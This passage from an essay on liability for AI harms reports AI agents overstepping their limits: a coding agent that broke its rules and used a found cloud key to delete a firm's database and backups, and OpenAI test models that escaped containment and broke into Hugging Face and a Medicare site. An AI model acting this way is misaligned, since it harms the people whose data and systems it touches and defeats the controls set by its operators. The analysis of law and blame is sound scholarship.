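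His claim about the audit trails is also too simple. OpenAI did tell its models to attempt advanced attacks, but by its own account the models inferred without being told that Hugging Face might have the answers. The model that entered the Medicare site had been given a research task. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case that fits the claim even less well. In April, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, a small software firm, when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found a key to the firm's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the main database and the backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it.

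If responsibility depends on who gave the instruction, a company could agree that its agent is a tool and still deny responsibility because nobody told it to do the harmful thing. Brinsa suggests a better basis, which is the access people gave the agent. The PocketOS agent disobeyed its rules but never exceeded its access, because the key worked and the cloud provider didn't ask for confirmation. People had supplied that access, just as people at OpenAI had chosen to run skilled hacking models with their safeguards off. OpenAI can fairly reply that it had isolated the test and that the models got out through a software flaw no one knew about. But the test was meant to measure how good the models were at exploiting flaws, so OpenAI had reason to expect this kind of escape even if it couldn't have predicted the route.

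Five days after Ferguson spoke, a senior FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the FTC planned to demand information from the companies and from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and to compel executives to testify. Reuters called the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents.

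The FTC may find it easier to punish a company for what it said about an incident than for the incident itself. Its power over unfair practices covers only those that cause substantial injury people could not avoid, and it isn't obvious which consumers the Hugging Face break-in injured. But Ferguson suggested that the agency's authority over companies that fail to disclose data breaches might extend to AI developers. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that the FTC can enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. He also expects that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. Such logs would help investigators whichever description is accurate. But Brinsa points out that Ferguson's remarks are not law, and a court could disagree with them.

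### The defence that California abolished

California had already barred one version of the "rogue" defence. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 and added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI as a machine-based system that has some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output. This definition is broad enough to include both the hospital's triage program and a hacking agent.

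AB 316 removes a defence but doesn't create a new kind of liability. The plaintiff still has to prove everything the claim requires, such as carelessness or a defect. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity".

Suppose a California hospital used the version of the triage program that kept learning, and the family of the woman who died sued the company. The company could not defend itself by saying that the program had raised its own alert threshold from 5 to 8 percent. It could still argue that a doctor would not have saved her, that it could not have foreseen how nurses would treat the alerts, or that the hospital was at fault for leaving too few nurses on duty.

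AB 316 bars the defence that a program acted autonomously, but a lawyer might use the same facts to argue that the company could not have foreseen what the program would learn. The family's lawyers could then ask whether the company had tested the program with tired nurses, and why it had set no upper limit on the threshold. The company would therefore have to talk about its own conduct, which in this case was poor. A defendant in a negligence case could still win if the harm was unforeseeable, so the law doesn't close the responsibility gap that Matthias described.

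AB 316 is harder to apply when several agents interact. Suppose a café's purchasing agent negotiates with a wholesaler's sales agent. The café's agent has to get the lowest price per kilo, and the wholesaler's agent offers bigger discounts on bigger orders, so within minutes they agree on four tonnes of coffee, which the café can neither store nor afford. Each developer had tested its agent with human customers and found nothing wrong.

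If the café sues both developers, neither can argue that its AI acted autonomously, but each can argue that it could not have foreseen how the other agent would respond and that the other developer was at fault. If the court accepts both arguments, the café gets nothing, even though the order would not have happened without both agents. The court could avoid that result by asking about precautions that don't depend on predicting the other agent. A spending limit, for example, would have stopped the order whatever the wholesaler's agent offered. The café may also have been careless if it could have set such a limit and didn't.

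An injury involving several AI agents is harder to compensate fully when one of them has no traceable owner. In California, each defendant pays for pain and suffering only in proportion to its own fault, so if a company persuades a jury to blame the missing owner, the victim could go without that owner's share of the money. The agent itself can't be assigned a share of the fault because it isn't a "person or entity".

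### Hacking laws and the problem of intent

A human who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face could go to prison. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing the week after Ferguson's remarks that this makes the law hard to apply to agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm agreed with Ferguson that agents don't act independently of their creators, but thought civil and criminal hacking laws were poorly suited to what agents do.

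The difficulty depends on the instruction. Someone who tells an agent to break into a rival's customer database intends the break-in, and the agent is only the means. Someone who asks the agent to find out what the rival charges may intend only to get the answer. If the agent then breaks into the database, the person didn't intend the break-in, and the agent isn't a person who could be guilty of anything. OpenAI's staff fall between these cases because they wanted the models to hack, but only inside the test.

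A law that requires intent can also reward vague instructions, which led to more cheating in the die-rolling experiments by Köbis and colleagues. Someone who suspects that an agent will break the law to reach a goal has a reason not to ask how it plans to do so. A prosecutor might prove that such a person was reckless, but that wouldn't be enough to show intent.

The hacking law's intent requirement leaves a different gap from the one that worried Matthias, because a company that lacked intent may well deserve blame for its carelessness. Congress wrote the law for people who break in on purpose. It could change that, but it would need to be careful, since without an intent requirement, a student whose agent strayed into a private part of a website could become a criminal.

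Civil negligence claims don't require intent, so they could cover some of these cases. But many American courts restrict such claims when the only loss is financial, as it often is after a break-in. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that agents might do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". That is true of some break-ins, but ordinary negligence law would apply if an agent injured someone because its developer had been careless.

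### What Congress has proposed

The Trump administration has said it prefers lawsuits to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". In October a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

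Lawsuits can do this only if the law gives victims a claim. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) thinks it often doesn't. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Senator Warner's office (2026), *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* and Stanciuc describe several ways members of Congress have proposed to fill these gaps.

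| Proposal from 2026 | What it would do | Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act | Require agents that handle consumers' accounts and data to protect their users in a "fiduciary-like manner", roughly as a trustee would | No, because OpenAI was running a test, not serving consumers |
| AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Lieu and Moran | Require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's order, and to report certain grave events | The shutdown power might have applied, but probably not the duty to report |
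| Senators Hawley and Murphy's bill | Make developers liable if they don't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities | Perhaps, if a court found OpenAI's containment unreasonable |
| Representative Trahan's draft bill | Make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care | Probably, because OpenAI's precautions would be no defence |

Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But the bill requires reports only of events that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test. Timing may explain this, since the draft was dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything. The drafters seem to have assumed that a model can misbehave safely during a test. They also set high thresholds for reporting, such as ten deaths or $100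 million in damage, though the list of reportable events includes loss of control.

The summary of Warner's draft says that an agent "must behave" in a fiduciary-like manner. Read literally, that would put the duty on software, which can't pay damages or apologise. To help anyone, the final bill will have to specify which company owes the duty. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

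### Europe's defective products and Britain's driverless cars

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer must compensate a person injured by its defective product even if the manufacturer was not at fault. Liability therefore depends on whether the product was defective, not on what its makers intended. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Hennis explains that it treats software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. The directive also covers damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, takes on the manufacturer's liability.

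The directive is stricter than AB 316 for the triage program that keeps learning. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to learn after it goes on sale, so a company can be liable for dangerous behavior that its program learns later. The hospital's understaffing would not reduce what the company owed the woman's family, although the company might recover some of the money from the hospital. If the program was too complex for the family to prove the defect, a court could presume one if they showed that it was likely.

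Manufacturers still have defences. The original program, with its fixed threshold of 5 percent, might not be defective at all, since any workable threshold misses someone. In most cases a manufacturer can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though the directive lets countries remove that defence. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals and because OpenAI's research prototype was never on the market.

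Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers only vehicles, but it goes furthest in protecting the user. When an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives. A company is responsible to the regulator for the car's driving, and the regulator can fine the company or withdraw the car's authorisation. The company and its managers can also be prosecuted for hiding safety information. Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer pays people injured while the car was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

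The car can require the user-in-charge to take over, and they lose their protection if they don't do so in time. But the car must give a warning they can notice and enough time to prepare, and it must handle the situation safely if they don't respond. An alert 0.2 seconds before a collision, like the one Rafaela Vasquez received in Uber's test car, would clearly fail that standard. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

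The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because her job was to watch the road, and a car that needs watching doesn't count as self-driving. It wouldn't protect drivers using Tesla's Autopilot either, for the same reason. Carmakers therefore have a motive to advertise a car as nearly self-driving while leaving the legal responsibility with the driver. The Act addresses this by regulating how companies describe their machines before anyone is hurt, which few laws do. It makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

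This arrangement would be difficult to copy for general AI agents. A regulator can test whether a car drives as safely as a careful and competent person, since driving is a familiar task and the car does little else. No such test exists for an agent whose tasks might range from booking a flight to rewriting a database.

### The case against heavier developer liability

Developers often don't control the conditions that make an agent dangerous. PocketOS had a key that could delete its data, and its cloud provider accepted the key without a second check. If Anthropic or Cursor had to pay for the whole loss, PocketOS and its provider would have less reason to be careful with the next key. Hennis gives a milder example in which a sales team lets an agent merge duplicate customer records, and the agent merges two that weren't duplicates. The developer is responsible if the merging feature was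 faulty, but the team let the agent change records without anyone reviewing the result.

Heavier liability could also discourage useful work. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr partly because it reasoned that a restriction without a proven violation would burden AI innovation, as Holland & Knight (2026) explains. Ferguson still thinks it is too early for new laws, and he has warned against listening only to established companies about how they would like to be regulated. The warning is sensible because a company as large as OpenAI can survive a verdict that would bankrupt a start-up, and it might welcome a rule that kept competitors out.

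The choice between the Hawley–Murphy approach, which asks whether a developer took reasonable care, and Trahan's, which makes care irrelevant, matters most for risky tests. Suppose a hacking test is worth $2.5 million to the company that runs it. Without special containment, it has a 5 percent chance of doing $100 million of damage to others. Containment costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1 percent. It is worth buying, because it prevents an average of $4 million in damage:

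(0.05 − 0.01) × $100 million = $4 million

Under a reasonable-care rule, the company buys the containment and then owes nothing if the test still goes wrong. It runs the test because the test is worth $2.5 million to it and costs it $2 million. Other people bear the remaining average loss of $1 million. Under strict liability, the company bears that loss too, which raises its cost to $3 million, so it cancels the test.

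If nobody else benefits from the test, cancelling it is the right result, because it does more harm than good. But suppose the test would also reveal flaws whose repair is worth $1 million to other companies. It would then be worth $3.5 million and cost $3 million, so strict liability would have prevented a test that was worth running. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it writes that defenders need models that can find weaknesses before attackers do.

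The argument is a good reason to be cautious about strict liability for all AI research, but a government could pay for tests that benefit everyone and still make the company compensate those it harms. Strict liability is easiest to justify for incidents like the one that began the debate. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test and had no say in its safeguards. OpenAI designed, deployed and operated the AI itself, so there was no customer whose carelessness the rule would have excused.

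## How responsibility can be divided among designers, deployers and operators

Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, the hospital death involved a separate designer (the software company), deployer (the hospital) and operator (the nurse). Each had a part in the death, but that doesn't settle what each is responsible for, or how much.

### Responsible for what?

Porter and colleagues start from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, such as a death. "Responsible" can refer to causes, duties, legal liability or moral responsibility.

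Moral responsibility can be divided into attributability and accountability. An occurrence is *attributable* to someone who caused it and met the conditions of control and knowledge. That person is also *accountable*, and so deserves resentment or punishment, only if they fell short of a duty or a general standard of care. If a company chose its threshold carefully, the choice could therefore be attributable to the company without the company deserving blame for it.

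Porter and colleagues try out the method on an imaginary crewless cargo ship controlled by an operator on shore. The operator sees that the ship is about to hit another vessel, but the radio link fails before she can act. The ship switches to steering itself. Rain and salt have coated its badly maintained cameras, so its software doesn't recognise the other vessel in time, and several sailors die in the collision.

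The method begins with who and what caused the collision, then adds each party's duties, possible legal liability and moral responsibility. The operator isn't morally responsible for failing to steer the ship, because she had no connection to it. But Porter and colleagues ask whether she could have raised an alarm with the other crew. If she could, she may be responsible for not doing so. Asking only whether she was "responsible for the accident" would have obscured the difference between these two omissions. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned and could have foreseen the danger of leaving them dirty.

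The same method gives this picture of the hospital case:

| Occurrence | Actor | Duty | What to ask about moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the alert at 5 percent | Software company | Make the program acceptably safe | Could it have foreseen such deaths, and was a lower threshold workable? |
| Leaving one nurse on duty | Hospital | Staff the desk so that someone can check ratings | Did it know how little time she would have? |
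| Accepting the rating | Nurse | Question ratings that look wrong | Did she have the time and information to doubt this one? |
| Showing "low risk" | Program | None, only a task | Nothing, because a program can't be morally responsible |

The nurse's duty is also open to criticism. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be achievable, clear, suited to its context and compatible with the person's other duties. If the hospital told her both to check every rating and to keep the queue moving, it gave her two duties she couldn't both fulfil.

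Porter and colleagues also write that responsibility must trace back to people and institutions unless it can "simply evaporate". Their conditions don't guarantee that it will trace back to anyone, since every actor in the table might fail to meet them. The method also doesn't rank the actors it identifies, so it could list a company that made a reckless choice alongside one that made a minor mistake.

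### How much depended on each party

Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way to measure how much an outcome depended on each party. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that party did. If that number is *k*, the party's *degree of responsibility* is

1/(*k* + 1)

Someone who didn't cause the outcome has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so *k* is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6.

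In the hospital, the man dies only if the threshold suppresses the alert and the nurse doesn't override the rating. Changing either would save him, so the designers and the nurse each have a degree of responsibility of 1. If a second nurse would have found time to examine him, the hospital's staffing decision also has a degree of 1. The three degrees add up to 3 because they aren't shares of a fixed total.

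The numbers change if either failure would have been enough on its own. Suppose a doctor comes only if the screen turns red and the nurse adds the patient to the doctor's list. The threshold suppresses the alert, and the nurse forgets the list. Correcting only one failure would no longer save the man, so *k* is 1 and each party has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

This result is odd. The company did the same thing in both versions, and its degree fell only because the nurse made a different mistake. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that one person's wrongdoing often does not reduce another wrongdoer's responsibility under American tort law, and they suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. That name would also discourage companies from misusing the number. If a board of eleven unanimously approves a dangerous product under majority rule, each director's degree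 is only 1/6, but it would be 1 if every director had a veto. A director who knew of the danger and voted yes did the same wrong under either rule, even though less depended on each director under majority rule.

The measure matches some of people's judgments. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that it was better than two simpler models at predicting how participants assigned responsibility in a game where teams counted triangles. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that also accounts for how normal an event seems, which influences these judgments. If accepting ratings is routine on every ward, people may overlook it and focus on the unusual staffing.

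### What each party believed beforehand

A party's degree of responsibility does not depend on what it knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a *degree of blame*, which is the party's expected degree of responsibility, given what it believed before it acted. To calculate it, one lists the situations the party thought possible, multiplies the probability of each by the party's degree of responsibility in it, and adds the results.

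Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none knows which. After they shoot, that marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one in ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The figures in this hospital calculation are invented, and they make the company look worse than in the original case. Before selling the program, the company tested it by replaying old cases to nurses working at the pace of a busy night shift. The nurses accepted every "low risk" label. For patients with stomach pain and a slight fever, the tests implied a 0.30 chance that the label would lead to a death a doctor could have prevented. The nurse on duty never saw these tests. She had read in the company's brochure that the program was an objective procedure,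 and she assumed the chance was 0.02.

If the patient dies, the designers and the nurse each have a degree of responsibility of 1, and if he lives, there is no death to be responsible for. Their degrees of blame are:

- Designers: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0 = 0.30
- Nurse: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

If the nurse had seen the test results and still accepted the label, her degree of blame would also have been 0.30. The brochure lowered her blame by changing what she believed, but it didn't lower the designers' blame, because they knew the test results. The hospital's blame depends on what its managers knew when they cut the shift. If they had read only the brochure, their blame would be low too, unless they should have asked for the test results.

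A reassuring process description can therefore excuse the person who relied on it without excusing the people who wrote it. A statement the company issues after the death doesn't change either figure, because both depend on what people believed before they acted.

The designers' 0.30 already includes the chance that a nurse will catch the mistake, which was zero in these tests. If the nurses had overridden a third of the dangerous labels, the designers' figure would have been 0.20:

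0.30 × 2/3 = 0.20

A nurse who knew the risk and accepted the label anyway would still have a blame figure of 0.30. Human supervision can therefore lower the designers' blame, but only if they have reason to think it works. Boeing relied on pilots to react quickly even though one of its own simulator tests had gone badly. A software company that merely assumed nurses would catch nine in ten dangerous labels would calculate its blame as 0.03, but it would need to justify that assumption.

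The figures also depend on which outcome one is asking about. The designers' one decision covers every hospital that uses the program. If ten such patients arrive at different hospitals, and their cases are independent, the chance that at least one dies is

1 − 0.70¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

The designers' degree of blame for at least one patient dying is therefore 0.97, because a lower threshold would have saved all ten patients. A nurse who sees only one of these patients has a degree of blame below 0.30 for the same outcome, even if she has read the tests.

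A high degree of blame doesn't prove wrongdoing. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had, though they think moral judgment needs both. If a lower threshold would have caused more deaths by lengthening the wait for the doctor, the designers were right to choose 5 percent, and their 0.30 reflects a justified risk. The calculation also assumes that the nurse was free to examine everyone in a queue of forty, which might have been impossible even if she had known the risk. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats intention separately from blameworthiness, which would help to distinguish a company that accepted the risk of these deaths from someone who wanted them.

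### What a party should have known

Under the calculation, a company seems to benefit from not testing. If the designers had skipped the tests and sincerely believed their own brochure, they would have assumed a chance of 0.02, and their degree of blame would have fallen to the nurse's level.

Chockler and Halpern anticipate this problem with the case of a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient has high blood pressure and dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what he believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that he should have checked the patient's blood pressure. His degree of blame is high if it is based on what he would then have known. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and people have to decide which to use.

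The fair choice is to judge the company that skipped its tests by what a careful company would have known, which gives 0.30. The nurse could not run such tests and saw only a label, so her figure stays at 0.02. It would be higher if she had ignored a warning from the hospital or if the man had looked gravely ill.

*Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of when ignorance is culpable. Under *volitionism*, which resembles Zimmerman's strict view, people are excused if they didn't know that they ought to inform themselves better. Under *attributionism*, they are to blame whenever their ignorance results from a lack of moral concern, so a company that never thought of testing because it didn't care about patients would be culpable. Attributionism is more plausible for a company that sells medical software, since thinking about what could hurt patients is part of its job.

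People generally blame the wilfully ignorant less than those who knew of the harm, but more than those who were ignorant by accident, according to experiments reviewed in *A Framework for Blaming Willful Ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025). Kirfel and colleagues suggest three reasons for the added blame. Observers may suspect that someone who avoids information already has an idea of what it would show. They may think that person would have gone ahead anyway, as participants did about a chief executive who chose not to learn whether a product was harmful. They may also see a lack of concern for others. People were more forgiving when the information was expensive to get.

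Carro and Lagnado found similar blame for a developer who skipped security tests and one who ignored the results. But the two versions also gave the user different instructions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

The measure can assign less responsibility to a more callous company, one that would have gone ahead despite bad test results. Suppose one company would have lowered its threshold after seeing bad results, and another would have sold the program unchanged. If neither runs the test, the man's death depends on the first company's failure to test, so that failure gets a degree of responsibility of 1. The second company's failure to test gets at most 1/2, because testing would not have changed what it sold. One can avoid this problem by assessing the decision to sell the program with that threshold, which was decisive for both companies, and by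 judging both on what a proper test would have shown.

### Dividing the bill

A court often has to turn such judgments into percentages that add up to 100, and neither measure produces these. Dividing the designers' 0.30 by the total of 0.32 would assign them 94 percent of the damages and the nurse 6 percent. But if she did everything a reasonable nurse could have done, she should pay nothing. Chockler and Halpern mention an alternative based on the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. If the company, the hospital and the nurse were all necessary for the death, this method would assign each a third, regardless of what each knew.

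American juries instead judge how much each party was at fault, and the law then determines who pays. Suppose a jury assigns 50 percent to the software company, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to the nurse. Under vicarious liability, the hospital would usually owe her share as well as its own. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania case in which a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court added the two, and the total of 64 percent put the employer over the state's 60 percent threshold for covering the whole loss. A nurse who becomes a moral crumple zone may therefore lose her job and reputation even when the hospital pays the damages.

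If each defendant owes only its own share and the software company is bankrupt, the man's family loses half the money. Under *joint and several liability*, the family could collect the full amount from the hospital, which could then try to recover the company's half. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, because jurors who can't assign fault to an AI often shift some of it to the victim.

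Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, which replaced its earlier AI act, divides responsibility between designers and deployers. It covers decisions in areas including jobs, loans, housing and health care. In discrimination suits, courts must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The legal-news site Mondaq reports that a developer isn't liable if the deployer used the system for an unintended purpose. The law also voids some contract terms that would make one party cover the other's liability, so a large vendor can't simply use its contract to pass the cost to a small clinic. The man's family couldn't rely on these rules unless the program had discriminated against him, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* notes that the act creates no new right to sue.

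### The records that settle the question

None of these methods works without evidence of who decided what, and when they knew about the danger. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list the information investigators need to explain an incident, including activity logs, system documentation, and details of the tools an agent could use. For the hospital, investigators would also need records of what people knew and decided:

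| Question | Records that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the death depend on the threshold? | The patient's data, his score, the program's version and what the screen showed |
| Who chose 5 percent, and why? | The design decision, the alternatives considered and the name of whoever approved it |
| What did the designers know? | Dated test results and reports of earlier deaths |
| What did the nurse believe? | The brochure, her training and any warnings she received |
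| What could each party have changed? | Software permissions, the contract and the staff rota |

For the version of the program that keeps learning, a log of every change would show when the threshold passed 5 percent and which closed alerts had moved it. For an AI agent, the key records are the instructions it received, the tools and passwords it could use, and each action it took. Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but they warn that this text doesn't always reflect how the model reached its decision. A log showing that an agent used a password to delete a database is firmer evidence than the agent's explanation of why it did so.

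Companies can't keep everything forever, because logs contain private information and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. They recommend longer storage for agents that do risky work, even if nothing has gone wrong. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have discovered its model's intrusion into the Medicare site. Deployers in Colorado must keep compliance records for at least three years after a decision, according to Mondaq.

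Records also have to reach the people who were harmed. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that, under the European Union's new product liability rules, an injured person can ask a court for access to relevant evidence that the manufacturer holds. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, according to the legal publisher Chambers. That gives a company a strong reason not to hide a bad test result, but it may have less effect on a company that never ran the test and has nothing to disclose. A court could judge that company's decision to sell the triage program by the risk a reasonable test would have found, 0.30, even if its managers sincerely believed the risk was 0.02.
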